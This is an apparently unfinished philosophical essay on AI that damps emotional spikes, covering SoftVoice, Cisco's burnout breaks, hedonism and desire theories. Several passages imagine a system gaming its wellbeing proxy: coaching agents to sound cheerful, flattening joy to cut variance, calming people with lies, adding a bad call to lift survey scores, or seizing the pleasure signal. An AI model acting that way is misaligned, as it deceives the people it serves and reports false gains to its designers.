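# Suppressing Emotional Spikes and Defining Wellbeing Objectives for AI

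## What it means to suppress an emotional spike

An emotional spike is a short, large change in a person's feelings from their usual level, up or down, such as a burst of anger, a fright or a rush of joy. A damping system is any system that makes such spikes smaller, rarer or less visible. Companies already sell damping software for call centres, where staff take angry calls all day and burnout is common. An AI system instructed to improve people's wellbeing (what is good for them in itself, unlike money, which is only useful to them) could have the same effect without anyone planning it, because flattening strong emotions may be the easiest way to follow the instruction. It is hard to say in the abstract whether that would be a success or a failure, so it helps to look first at two systems that companies have built.

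### Two systems in call centres

SoftVoice makes angry callers sound calm to the person who answers the phone. The Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank launched it commercially on 2 February 2026. The idea came from an in-house venture programme, and in 2024 SoftBank was still calling it "Emotion Canceling".

The operator presses a button in the SoftVoice application, before or during a call, and can choose among 150 voice patterns, according to Mynavi News' *怒り声→怖くない声にAI変換、ソフトバンクの“カスハラ”対策「SoftVoice」* (2026). The software then analyses acoustic features of the caller's speech, such as pitch and intensity, and shifts the aggressive ones towards a calmer tone before the sound reaches the operator (SoftBank, 2026). The words don't change, so the operator still hears any insults, but in a milder voice. If abuse continues or a call runs long, the operator can ask a manager to approve one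 of three grades of automated warning, which is played to the caller.

The conversion doesn't change the caller's anger or its cause, and SoftBank describes no step at which the software measures the operator's feelings. In The Japan News' *SoftBank Launches AI Service for Call Centers That Converts Harsh Customer Voices* (2026), an official explains why the company alters only the tone. Harassment and legitimate complaints are often hard to tell apart, the official says, so it makes sense to remove the upsetting part and keep the content.

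SoftBank tested the conversion on about 300 people, some with experience of telephone work and some without. They rated how angry callers sounded on a seven-point scale, and Mynavi News gives the averages as 6.5 without the conversion and 4.2 with it. That is a drop of about 35 percent, to near the middle of the scale. The Japan News reported the result as a cut of over 30 percent in employees' "mental burdens", but the test measured how angry callers sounded, not the strain on operators over time. SoftBank itself suggests only that the system can reduce stress.

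First Horizon, a US bank, ran a pilot that aimed to calm its call-centre agents rather than change the callers. The networking company Cisco supplied the call-centre software and a model that estimates how stressed each agent is. Thrive Global, a wellness company founded by Arianna Huffington, supplied short calming videos called Thrive Reset. TechSpot, relaying an article in the trade paper American Banker, lists the inputs to the stress score: customers' survey data, the time they had spent in queues and automated phone menus, and the number of times they had called back. A Cisco executive said the estimate can also draw on an agent's own language, since stress makes it slightly harsher. Most of the listed inputs describe the customer's experience, so the model infers an agent's stress largely from the agent's circumstances.

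When the score neared an agent's breaking point, the system played a montage of personal photographs, such as family and holiday pictures, set to music, with inspirational messages at the top and a breathing guide at the bottom. Agents picked the photographs and songs. According to Cisco (2023), a reset lasted 60 seconds and was meant to relax the agent before the next call. Inquirer POP! reported that the customer meanwhile went to the next available agent. The montage did not change the queues, the callers or the number of calls in a shift.

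Cisco has since changed the product. According to Cisco's documentation, the current version trains a separate model for each agent on metrics and transcripts from at least 120 recent calls, and produces a burnout score at the end of every call. When the score crosses a threshold, the software offers the agent a one-minute break, at most once every 90 minutes and three times a shift.

Reports conflict on whether First Horizon ever adopted the system. TechSpot described the bank as using it, and PC Gamer's *Tough day at the office* said that the bank was rolling it out and should have reached 3,000 agents "by now". Both outlets relied on the American Banker article, so neither independently confirms the other, and PC Gamer deduced the 3,000 figure from a plan. The bank's vice president for voice services, Jason O'Dell, had told American Banker that the bank was "all in", but social media users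 then called the scheme bleak and dystopian. Mitchell (2024), in *First Horizon Bank Receives Backlash for “Bleak” Tactic to Tackle Contact Center*, reproduced the bank's reply that the initiatives had "not been rolled out" to its contact-centre teams and were among the options it had explored. The bank had a motive to play the scheme down after the ridicule, but it also knows whether it deployed the system. The safest reading is that First Horizon ran pilots and, as of July 2024, denied having gone beyond them.

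The burnout figures all come from the companies. TechSpot reports that in the bank's nine-week test with 30 workers, burnout fell by 13 percent, handling times improved fourfold and customer satisfaction rose by 2 percent. In a six-week test with 160 agents and 14 supervisors, burnout fell by 20 percent. Cisco had earlier announced a 60-day trial at an unnamed financial services customer, with the same fourfold improvement and a rise in satisfaction from 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5. That is also a 2 percent rise, so this is probably the same trial as the nine-week test. According to Mitchell, the vendor claimed that across all its trial customers, stress reports fell by 13 to 15 percent and handling times grew 40 to 50 percent less than they otherwise would have, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold improvement.

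None of these accounts explains how burnout was measured. The level could come from the agents' answers to a questionnaire or from the model's own score, and the two would mean very different things. The accounts also don't compare burnout after a montage with burnout after a minute of plain rest. The figures support only the claim that a number the companies call burnout fell during two short trials.

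### Four ways to damp an emotion

"Reducing anger" can mean several different things. Suppose Ruth works in an insurance office. Her manager approves a day off, then docks her a day's pay for taking it, and she is furious when she sees her payslip. Her employer has a system for calming staff, which could reduce her anger in four ways.

It could remove the cause. The system flags the deduction to the payroll department, which refunds the money. The manager apologises, and Ruth's anger fades because she no longer has anything to be angry about.

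The system could calm Ruth by changing how she interprets the situation, which psychologists call reappraisal. It might tell her that the payroll software made the deduction by mistake and that her manager doesn't know about it. Her pay is still short, but she no longer believes that anyone has wronged her. It matters whether this explanation is true, although her voice will sound the same either way. If it is true, she has learned something about her situation, but if her manager made the deduction on purpose, the system has calmed her with a falsehood.

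The system could also dull the feeling by playing Ruth music, leading her through a breathing exercise, or showing her photographs of her children. She would still think the deduction unfair but feel less strongly about it. Dulling a single episode differs from emotional blunting, which is a reduced capacity to feel emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant. A minute of breathing exercises is not blunting, but a system that intervened at every spike for years might come closer to it.

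Lastly, it could hide the expression. Ruth writes her manager an angry email, and the system rewrites it as a polite query before it goes out. She is still as angry as before, but her manager can't tell. When people do this themselves, by keeping a straight face or a level voice, psychologists call it expressive suppression. That takes some effort, and a filter removes the need for it, so findings about people who hide their own feelings may not carry over to software that does it for them.

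| What the system does | Is the pay still missing? | Does Ruth think someone wronged her? | Does she feel angry? | Can her manager tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the cause | No | Yes, but he has put it right | Less and less | He knows what happened |
| Changes her interpretation | Yes | No | Hardly | No |
| Dulls the feeling | Yes | Yes | Less | Less easily |
| Hides the expression | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

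The office gets quieter in all four, so a device that analyzes Ruth's voice or emails may not be able to distinguish them, even though she gets her money only in the first.

Neither call-centre system fits in a single row. SoftVoice hides the expression of the caller's anger from the operator. For the operator, it also removes one cause of distress, the hostile tone, but leaves the abusive words and the unreasonable demand. A Thrive Reset mainly dulls the feeling, though Cisco's video library also includes gratitude exercises, which may work partly by changing how people interpret events. The stress score by itself belongs in none of the four rows. Cisco suggests that employers use it to offer breaks and to adjust shifts, staffing and call routing, and those adjustments address causes.

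### Affect, objectives and proxies

Affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. Suppose we could measure it on a scale from −10 to +10, and that Ruth spends most of her days at about +2. The payslip sends her to −7 for an hour. The following week her daughter passes an exam, and Ruth is at +8 for an evening. Both are spikes, the first 9 points below her usual level and the second 6 points above it. A system that halved every departure from her usual level would hold her at −2.5 over the payslip and +5 over the exam, reducing her joy as well as her misery. A system that acted only on downward spikes would not dampen her joy over the exam, but it would have to distinguish downward spikes from upward ones, and a raised, excited voice can accompany either.

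An objective is the quantity that a system is built or trained to increase. In one common way of training AI systems, the objective is a reward. The system tries actions and receives a number after each, and training makes the actions that earned high numbers more likely. The system doesn't need to understand why the number went up. Whoever writes the reward has to include everything that matters, or at least something that rises and falls with it.

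No instrument measures wellbeing directly, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about. The anger rating in SoftBank's test is a distant proxy. It measures how angry a caller sounds to a listener, which affects how stressed an operator feels, which in turn affects how well the operator's life is going. Cisco's burnout score is also a proxy, and Cisco warns that the scores are approximations.

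Neither product is free to choose how to improve its proxy. A human operator switches SoftVoice on, and a fixed threshold triggers Cisco's breaks. But Cisco also lets customers read the burnout score through a programming interface and attach their own actions to it. If an employer connected the score to an AI system, rewarded the system for lowering it, and let the system choose how, it could redraw the rota, explain a misunderstanding, play a video or coach the agents to sound cheerful. Actions that lowered the score equally would earn equal rewards, even though a new rota changes the agents' working day and coaching might change only the transcript.

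### What the proxy stands for

How good a proxy for wellbeing is depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that. Their accounts fall into three broad families. In hedonism, wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. In preference-based accounts, it is getting what one wants, or what one would want under stated conditions such as being well informed. In objective-list accounts, several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them.

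Each family leads a designer to ask a different question about Ruth's payslip. One is how bad the hour felt and what came after it. Another is whether she wanted her anger reduced or her money back. The third is whether she lost anything worth having when she stopped being angry.

The points above concern whether damping is good for the person. Whether it respects the person is a separate question. Suppose the system secretly rewrites Ruth's emails, and as a result she has fewer quarrels and her life goes better by any account of wellbeing. She might still object, on finding out, that nobody had the right to decide how angry her manager should think she was. This is a complaint about paternalism, interference with a person's choices for that person's own good, and her improved wellbeing does not answer it. Conversely, Ruth might read a full description of the filter, switch it on herself,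 and be worse off in a year because her manager never learned that he had anything to put right.

Existing systems give some people more say than others. With SoftVoice, only the operator has the button. With Cisco's current product, an administrator chooses which agents' stress the model estimates. Cisco recommends telling those agents that the feature is on and uses AI, and its guidelines rule out using the scores to appraise, pay or penalise them. The caller's position is odder because SoftVoice alters his voice for someone else's wellbeing. Even a complete answer about what is good for the operator would leave open what, if anything, the company owes the caller.

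## Wellbeing as pleasure, and how to add it up over time

Hedonism is the easiest account of wellbeing for a designer to turn into a number. If a person's life goes well to the extent that it feels good, the designer needs only a record of how the person feels and a rule for adding those feelings up. Even if the record is accurate, whether a damping system looks beneficial or harmful depends heavily on the rule.

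### From Bentham to the affect integral

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, gave a version of the rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The value of a pleasure or pain to the person who has it depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. Anyone judging an act should also consider what follows, since a pleasure can lead to pains and a pain to pleasures. Bentham says to add up the pleasures and pains separately, then take the balance. He didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision, only to keep it in mind.

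Ruth's anger over her docked pay shows why later effects matter. The anger is painful, but if it leads her to go to the payroll office and she gets her money back, her relief counts too. A system that calms her within a minute and stops counting there leaves out the later pleasures and pains that Bentham's sum includes.

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would do the measuring. It would register a person's pleasure continuously and trace it as a curve, and the area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's happiness over the period. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors took up the idea a century later. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, work out what one has to assume for the area to be the right answer. If *u(t)* is how good or bad a person feels at time *t*, the total over a period of length *T* is

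W = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

With one reading a day, this is the sum of the readings. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) gave that name to an assessment built this way from a dense record of momentary experience. The feelings are subjective, but a fixed rule combines them, so the result doesn't depend on the person's overall impression of the period.

Ruth's two spikes show how much duration matters. Her misery over the payslip lasted an hour, and her joy over the exam lasted an evening, say four hours. Halving both would spare her 4.5 points of misery for one hour and take away 3 points of joy for four. She would gain 4.5 and lose 12, so she would end up worse off, even though the low was the bigger spike.

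Kahneman and colleagues prove that anyone who accepts three axioms must rank periods by an integral of the readings, possibly after rescaling them. The axioms are that adding a stretch of time that feels neutral changes nothing, that making any moment feel better never lowers the total, and that replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before and after. The rescaling has to keep zero at zero and can never rank a worse feeling above a better one. To add up the raw readings, one must also assume that a one-point step means the same everywhere on the scale.

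The authors also explain why they don't simply infer what is good for people from their choices, as economists usually do. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he uses it. He forgets each shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters even though one of them hurts him.

### Capping two people's weeks

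The table shows how two people are affected by a damping system that keeps a person's daily affect between −3 and +3, and by a gentler version that limits only the lows. The last two columns concern a penalty for instability, discussed next.

| Person and treatment | Monday to Sunday | Total | Variance | Score with k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left alone | 1, 1, 8, 1, −8, 1, 3 | 7 | 19.1 | −2.83 |
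| A, highs and lows capped | 1, 1, 3, 1, −3, 1, 3 | 7 | 3.4 | 0.31 |
| A, only lows capped | 1, 1, 8, 1, −3, 1, 3 | 12 | 9.3 | −0.16 |
| B, left alone | 1, 1, 8, 1, −4, 1, 6 | 14 | 13.1 | −0.63 |
| B, highs and lows capped | 1, 1, 3, 1, −3, 1, 3 | 7 | 3.4 | 0.31 |
| B, only lows capped | 1, 1, 8, 1, −3, 1, 6 | 15 | 11.6 | −0.17 |

The full cap lowers A's Wednesday by 5 points and raises A's Friday by 5. A's total stays at 7, so a pure hedonist has no reason to prefer either version of the week. For B, the cap lowers Wednesday by 5 points and Sunday by 3 but raises Friday by only 1. B's total falls from 14 to 7, and B's capped week is identical to A's.

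For a hedonist, damping is good when it removes more misery than joy. A designer can't tell whether it will do so from the size of the spikes alone. Capping only the lows can never reduce the week's total, so a hedonist will usually prefer it, provided it doesn't make later weeks worse. A hedonist counts A's −8 the same whether it came from a migraine or a funeral.

Losing spikes also doesn't in itself lower the sum. A person who felt exactly +2.1 every day would total 14.7, slightly more than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives a more extreme case. A soul waiting to be born can choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If Bentham is right, a long enough oyster life must be better. Many people say they would refuse the oyster's life, however long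 it lasted, though some hedonists accept the conclusion.

John Stuart Mill avoided this problem by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and duration, so that no amount of a lower pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. That could protect some of B's highs from the cap. But if a pleasure counts for more because it is noble, something besides pleasantness makes it valuable, so critics have long doubted that Mill's position is still hedonism.

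### Penalising instability

A designer might look at A's week and feel that the capped version is better, even though the totals are equal. One way to build that feeling into an objective is to subtract a penalty:

score = mean − k × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the daily readings from the week's mean, and *k* sets how heavily instability counts. The full cap lowers B's mean from 2 to 1 and the variance from 13.1 to 3.4, so the damped week scores higher if *k* is above 1 ÷ 9.7, or about 0.10. A designer could easily pick such a value without noticing that they have instructed the system to halve B's average happiness.

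At *k* = 0.2, the full cap now beats the gentler version for both people, so a system that could leave their good days alone has a reason to flatten them. Someone who feels nothing for a week scores 0, which is higher than the score for B's original week. And if B's Wednesday rises from 8 to 9 and nothing else changes, B's score drops from −0.63 to −0.85. This violates the axiom that making a moment better never lowers the total.

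Small penalties aren't safe either. Suppose the system can move every reading halfway towards the week's mean. The total stays the same and the variance falls to a quarter of its original value. Damping then scores higher with any *k* above zero, for anyone whose feelings vary at all.

The unpleasantness of swings doesn't justify the penalty, because if B finds them exhausting, B's readings already include that exhaustion, and subtracting it again counts it twice. Swings might also cause trouble later, in B's health or friendships. That would be a good reason to measure later weeks, and it would tie the size of *k* to evidence about how emotional variability relates to wellbeing, but it wouldn't make variability bad in itself.

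The formula's resemblance to one that investors use, average return minus a penalty for risk, does little to justify it. An investor dislikes variance because only one of the possible returns will occur, and it may be a bad one, whereas B lives through all seven days.

A better reason is that extreme misery may be worse than its numerical rating. Kahneman and colleagues' axioms allow for this because they let the readings be rescaled. If every negative point counts double, the full cap raises the value of A's week from −1 to 4, so damping helps A. It lowers the value of B's week from 10 to 4, so damping still harms B. Giving the lows more weight captures most of what seems right about the penalty, and it never gives a system a reason to reduce joy when it could leave joy alone.

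A change for the worse might also be bad in itself, beyond the lower level it leads to. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow holds a view of this kind about whole lives, which Guy Fletcher summarises in *All's Well That Ends Well?* as the view that losses in wellbeing are bad for a person and gains are good. But if gains and losses count equally, the ups and downs in the middle cancel, leaving only the difference between the last day and the first. B's week climbs from 1 to 6, and the cap would cut that climb to 2 points. This simplified version would favour calm only if losses counted for more than gains. Kahneman suggests in *Objective happiness* that the imbalance between losses and gains is perhaps stronger in people's decisions than in what they feel.

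### Memory doesn't add up moments

Kahneman and colleagues review several experiments which show that people's answers about how an experience felt, given afterwards, don't match the integral of their feelings over time. So a designer who can't follow those feelings from moment to moment won't get the integral by asking people later.

In one of them, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter, without telling them, let the water warm by one degree. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus half a minute of milder pain. Later the experimenter asked which trial they would rather repeat, and 69 percent chose the long one. Of the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased during the extra half-minute, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of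 the other 11.

The proposed explanation is the peak-end rule. People judge an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last moments, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. Patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the whole procedure. The average of peak and end discomfort correlated 0.67 with the later rating. The procedure's length, which varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes, correlated only 0.03. A randomised trial with 682 patients confirmed that leaving the tube in place for about an extra minute, with mild discomfort, improved patients' opinion of the procedure.

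The peak-end rule matters for anyone who scores a damping system by survey. An operator who takes four unpleasant calls, rated −2, −7, −3 and −6, has a total of −18 and a peak-end average of −6.5, the mean of the worst call and the last. A fifth unpleasant call at −2 lowers the total to −20 but raises the peak-end average to −4.5. If the rule held for shifts, a system could raise the end-of-shift survey score by giving the operator one more mildly annoyed customer.

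The experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, so they don't justify applying the rule directly to a week like A's or B's. The rule also doesn't support capping highs, because an intense pleasure improves the memory of a pleasant episode just as an intense pain worsens the memory of an unpleasant one.

A hedonist can reply that because memory makes mistakes, we should trust the moment-by-moment record instead. That seems right for judging the past, but remembering also involves feelings. Kahneman liked to tell of a man who complained that a screech at the end of a symphony recording had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman thought it had ruined only the man's memory, because the music before the screech had been just as good. Daniel Read points out in *Back to Kahneman* (2024) that the man will keep feeling disappointed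 whenever he thinks of it, and that this disappointment is also an experience. A party likewise gives pleasure through anticipation before it starts and through memory long after it ends.

B's +8 on Wednesday may therefore be worth more than 8. If B still enjoys thinking about it ten years later, the cap removes some of that pleasure as well, and a sum that stops on Sunday leaves it out.

### Whether order matters

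Reversing B's week to 6, 1, −4, 1, 8, 1, 1 leaves its total and variance unchanged. The axioms of Kahneman and colleagues imply that order doesn't matter, because only the time spent at each level counts. Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that ignoring order is a mistake for longer stretches of life.

David Velleman asks the reader to compare two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and rises to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins blissfully and slides into disaster and a miserable old age. Suppose every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still call the rising life better. His argument works even if they are wrong, because their judgement seems at least reasonable, and it would make no sense if wellbeing simply added up over time.

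Velleman thinks it matters how the events in a life bear on each other, and he doesn't think later pleasures count for more just because they come later. When a politician struggles for years and finally wins office, his success makes the struggles worthwhile, whereas one who wins the lottery and retires early has only been lucky, even if the two are equally well off from then on. Similarly, suppose a person's first ten years of marriage are unhappy. The couple might work through their troubles and become happy together, or they might divorce and the person might become just as happy with someone new. The bad years feel equally bad in both cases, but in the first the person can see them as having contributed to the later happiness.

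A defender of the sum can say that people don't accept that the moments are equal. Perhaps they still assume that misery in old age is worse than misery in childhood. The peak-end findings raise another doubt. If memory overweights endings, the preference for lives that end well may come from the same habit that made people choose more cold water. This is a serious problem for the argument from the rising and falling lives, but not for the one from the two marriages, because both versions go from ten bad years to the same contentment.

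Other philosophers try to keep the addition but change what is added. Gil Hersch and Daniel Weltman, in *A new well-being atomism* (2023), hold that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments, but they want an account of momentary wellbeing that can also capture relationships between moments. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, allows a later event to change how good an earlier one was. Winning a trophy is worth more, even at the time, if it turns out to be the start of a career than if disgrace follows. These views make adding up moments more defensible, but they don't support the affect integral, because a record of the winner's feelings on the day would be the same in both cases.

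Suppose B's bad Friday was a quarrel with a partner and the good Sunday was their reconciliation. Velleman counts the bad moment as bad, so he need not object to easing B's distress on Friday. But if the system calms B so much that the couple never quarrel, they may never settle the underlying disagreement. Velleman wrote about years and decades, so we shouldn't rely too heavily on an example that covers a single week. Still, his argument gives designers a reason to check whether people deal with the cause of their anger or distress after the system reduces it. It doesn't give designers a reason to reward the system for a rising trend in wellbeing, which the system could produce by making Monday worse.

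### Whether affect is the right thing to add

Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an old objection that no single sensation seems common to everything people enjoy, from eating hamburgers to reading Shakespeare. Hedonists have responded with other accounts of pleasure, some of which lead to a different conclusion about damping emotional spikes.

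The philosopher Fred Feldman holds that the pleasure that matters is an attitude. A person takes pleasure in something by being pleased about it or enjoying it, with or without any special sensation. Dulling a feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, therefore matters less. A breathing exercise may slow Ruth's pulse but do little for her wellbeing if she remains just as displeased about her pay. A system that took away the rush she felt at her daughter's exam result would do little harm to her wellbeing if she were still as pleased about the result. The arithmetic of the capped weeks stays the same, but the numbers must now represent how pleased or displeased people are about things, which a stress reading from the voice could easily miss.

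Feldman also describes a variant in which pleasure counts for more if its object is real. Suppose the system falsely tells Ruth that a software error caused the deduction, and she is relieved. Her relief counts fully under ordinary hedonism but less under this variant, because what she is relieved about isn't true.

Daniel Haybron, another philosopher, identifies happiness with a person's overall emotional condition. This includes deep or lasting moods and emotions, as well as the person's tendency to fall into one mood rather than another. A passing pleasure such as a tasty snack hardly affects it. On this account, easing a resentment that colours Ruth's whole month would make her much happier, but trimming a brief fright that leaves no trace would do almost nothing. If years of damping left her harder to cheer up, she would be less happy even on a day when her readings were fine, because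 her tendency would have changed. Haybron doesn't claim that happiness is all there is to wellbeing. A designer who adopted his account would want to know about emotional blunting long before it lowered the weekly total.

### The experience machine

All these versions still measure wellbeing largely by a person's state of mind. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick challenged that idea by imagining a machine that could give you any experience you like. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought you should not plug in for life. If he's right, and the machine would give you more pleasure than your real life, then something other than pleasure matters to how well your life goes.

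People may refuse to plug in for reasons unrelated to wellbeing, such as a worry that the machine will break down or a sense of duty to others. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) sets aside the duties by asking the reader to imagine being the last person alive, so that the question is only whether plugging in would be good for that person.

Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's current situation, is harder to set aside. When told that they are already in such a machine and asked whether they want to leave, people are much more willing to stay than Nozick's argument would suggest. Perhaps people who refuse to plug in are mostly attached to the life they know. This considerably weakens the evidence from refusals, but it doesn't show that reality is worth nothing, because someone who has spent years inside may also be reluctant to lose the people they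 believe they love.

Another version of the case avoids status quo bias because it doesn't ask anyone to switch. One person lives a happy and accomplished life. A second person spends a whole life in a machine that plays back a recording of the first person's experiences, with a little extra pleasure at the end. Hedonism implies that the second life is better, which many people find hard to believe.

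Roger Crisp, a philosopher sympathetic to hedonism, suggests that such intuitions are useful rather than accurate. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so they do better if they care about friendship and achievement for their own sake. This explains why a hedonist might have these intuitions and still reject them. But the explanation mainly persuades people who already have other grounds for hedonism, because the intuitions would be equally useful if they were true.

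The question comes up on a smaller scale for a damping system whenever a lie is the quickest way to calm someone. If Ruth never learns that her manager docked her pay on purpose, and losing the money never makes her feel worse, hedonism implies that the false explanation did not harm her wellbeing. On this view, the lie can be bad for her only through its effects on how she feels, such as her anger if she finds out.

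### What a designer gains and risks

A designer can use hedonism to show that some damping is harmful. Capping B's week halves B's total, a loss that the objective "keep people calm" doesn't measure. Hedonism also covers those who can't say what they want from life. The Happier Lives Institute makes this point about dogs, which have no view on how their lives are going overall but can plainly suffer, and the same is true of infants. Reports of momentary affect are an established way to measure wellbeing as hedonism defines it.

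The first risk is that the record is incomplete. Read notes that people who are asked how happy they are at a party may report only the happiness the party gives them, and overlook the medical result they are waiting for. An operator rating a call could make the same mistake. Read also warns that one part of life is rarely independent of the rest, and he couldn't think of an episode that could be added to any life without changing anything else in it. A system that totals each shift separately will miss how a calm shift affects the following month. Measuring over a longer period helps, as long as the designer doesn't give immediate relief more weight than later harms.

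A more capable system might also find a way to control the pleasure signal directly, which would raise the total without improving anything the designer wanted to improve.

Even if the record were complete, pleasure might not be the right thing to maximise. Daniel Hausman, in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), criticises equating welfare with a sum of momentary pleasures and argues that economists do better to measure the satisfaction of preferences. Kahneman and colleagues themselves limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experience a relevant standard, and they say that this doesn't cover every human outcome. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who, at least in legend, struggled all his life without reward. He might have preferred that life to a happier, unremarkable one, even if someone had measured his misery accurately.

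A designer who adopts hedonism should therefore first decide which feelings the system may try to change. The pain of a medical procedure is a strong candidate, since the patient gains nothing from feeling more of it. A caller's abusive tone may be another. Ruth's anger is a poor candidate while she is still missing a day's pay.

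## Wellbeing as getting what one wants, and whose judgement to use

On preference-based accounts of wellbeing, also called desire theories, Ruth is better off when she gets what she wants. She wants her money back, and a calming video doesn't get it for her, however much better she feels afterwards. If the payroll office refunds her without telling her, she is better off from that moment, even though she feels no different. These accounts also explain why someone might refuse Nozick's experience machine, since a person who wants a friend doesn't get one by seeming to have one.

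Defining wellbeing as getting what one wants appeals to designers because nobody has to decide for Ruth what is good for her. But Ruth wants some things only for a minute and some because she has her facts wrong, so the designer still has to choose which of her preferences to count.

### Which preferences count

Economists call a preference that they infer from someone's choices a revealed preference. The evidence is cheap, and it shows what people do when something is at stake. Machine-learning researchers use the same idea but allow for mistakes, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. In a common model, the probability that a person chooses option *c* depends on *U(c)*, how much they can expect to value it:

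P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

The number β sets how reliably people choose what they value. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the option they value most. Suppose Ruth can play a calming video or write to payroll, and she plays the video three times out of four. With β at 1, the model assigns the video a value about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than writing to payroll.

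That inference is wrong if Ruth plays the video because her manager is watching. Choices reflect habit, addiction and pressure as well as what people value. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A better model of human error only partly solves this, because the same choices fit many combinations of wants and mistakes. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out the absurd possibility that people systematically choose what they least want.

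Asking Ruth avoids some of this. Her stated preference is whatever she ranks higher when someone asks, and she can rank options she has never had, such as a refund when the software offers only videos. But her answer may depend on the wording. People like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, even if both imply the same odds. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites this finding among others to argue that people often construct their preferences while answering. Ruth might say yes to "Would you like to feel calmer?" and no to "Would you like to mind less about your missing pay?", although both questions describe the same video.

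An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them properly. This rule deals well with the lie about the payroll software. Ruth wouldn't drop the matter if she knew the truth, so dropping it is bad for her, even if she never finds out.

But somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and how much thinking is enough, and Edelman and colleagues argue that these decisions bring in standards from outside the person's preferences. For example, a designer who sees grief as pointless suffering would give a widower different information from a designer who sees it as a way of honouring his wife.

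Learning the facts can also fail to weaken a worthless desire. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and you have a lifetime's supply, so you can always satisfy the desire before it starts to hurt. You know all this and still want the drug.

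Suppose we score a life by adding up the strength of every satisfied desire and subtracting the strength of every frustrated one. If the morning desire has strength 8, a year of injections adds 8 × 365 = 2,920 points. Your desire not to be an addict has strength 10 and is frustrated, so subtracting it leaves 2,910. By this measure, the addiction has done you a great deal of good, which is hard to believe.

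Parfit's alternative counts only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The morning cravings then no longer count, and only the −10 remains. The case matters for damping because a system could create the same kind of desire. A year of calming clips might leave a call-centre agent unable to face a call without one. If the system then supplied a clip every time, it would satisfy a strong desire forty times a day, but the agent would have been better off without the desire.

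The philosopher Chris Heathwood draws a different distinction, between what a person finds truly appealing and what the person is merely disposed to try to get. The addict reaches for the syringe without finding anything about it appealing. Some local desires seem to be true desires too, although Plant treats them as mere dispositions and only global desires as ones we truly have. When Ruth looks forward to an evening with her daughter, she isn't considering her life as a whole, yet the evening truly appeals to her. Heathwood's distinction lets a designer count the evening towards wellbeing and ignore the injection, but it is hard to apply because a record of clicks and choices shows only what people are disposed to do.

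### Life satisfaction as a theory of wellbeing

Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of how their life is going overall. Social scientists mostly use it as a survey measure, but some philosophers think wellbeing is life satisfaction. On this view, if van Gogh judged his life of struggle better than a happier, unremarkable one, that judgement made it better for him.

Michael Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory is Parfit's global desire theory under another name. He thinks you can judge how your life is going overall only by comparing it with how you want it to go. Daniel Haybron had distinguished the two theories on the grounds that life satisfaction is a state of mind, whereas a desire can come true without anyone noticing. If you want there to be cheese on the moon and someone secretly puts some there, you have got what you wanted but are no more satisfied. Plant replies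 that either theory can be about states of mind alone or can also depend on the facts. Heathwood defends a desire theory on which wellbeing consists in believing that you are getting what you want. Wayne Sumner, the leading defender of life satisfaction, doesn't count satisfaction that rests on false information, so on his view someone happily unaware of a partner's affairs is not doing well. Plant's reply is convincing, but it means that a designer who adopts "life satisfaction" must still decide whether Ruth's false relief counts.

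Plant also thinks the theory is mistaken. If your own verdict determines how well your life is going, you can have a perfect life by deciding to judge it perfect, which Plant says he has done as an easy precaution. Sumner requires the verdict to be informed and free from manipulation, but a verdict could meet both conditions and still be based on any true fact, such as that two is a prime number.

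It's doubtful that anyone can sincerely believe such a thing just by deciding to, which weakens the objection as it applies to individuals. But a damping system could produce the favourable verdict without any such decision, by changing the person's mood or expectations and leaving the rest of their life alone. Sumner could call this manipulation and discount the verdict, but he would then need to explain which changes to a person's mind are manipulative.

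Another objection is that dogs and some people with cognitive disabilities can't make the judgement at all. The theory implies that they have no wellbeing, so even agony can't make them worse off. Someone designing a system for patients with advanced dementia would need at least one other account of wellbeing.

### When the treatment changes the judge

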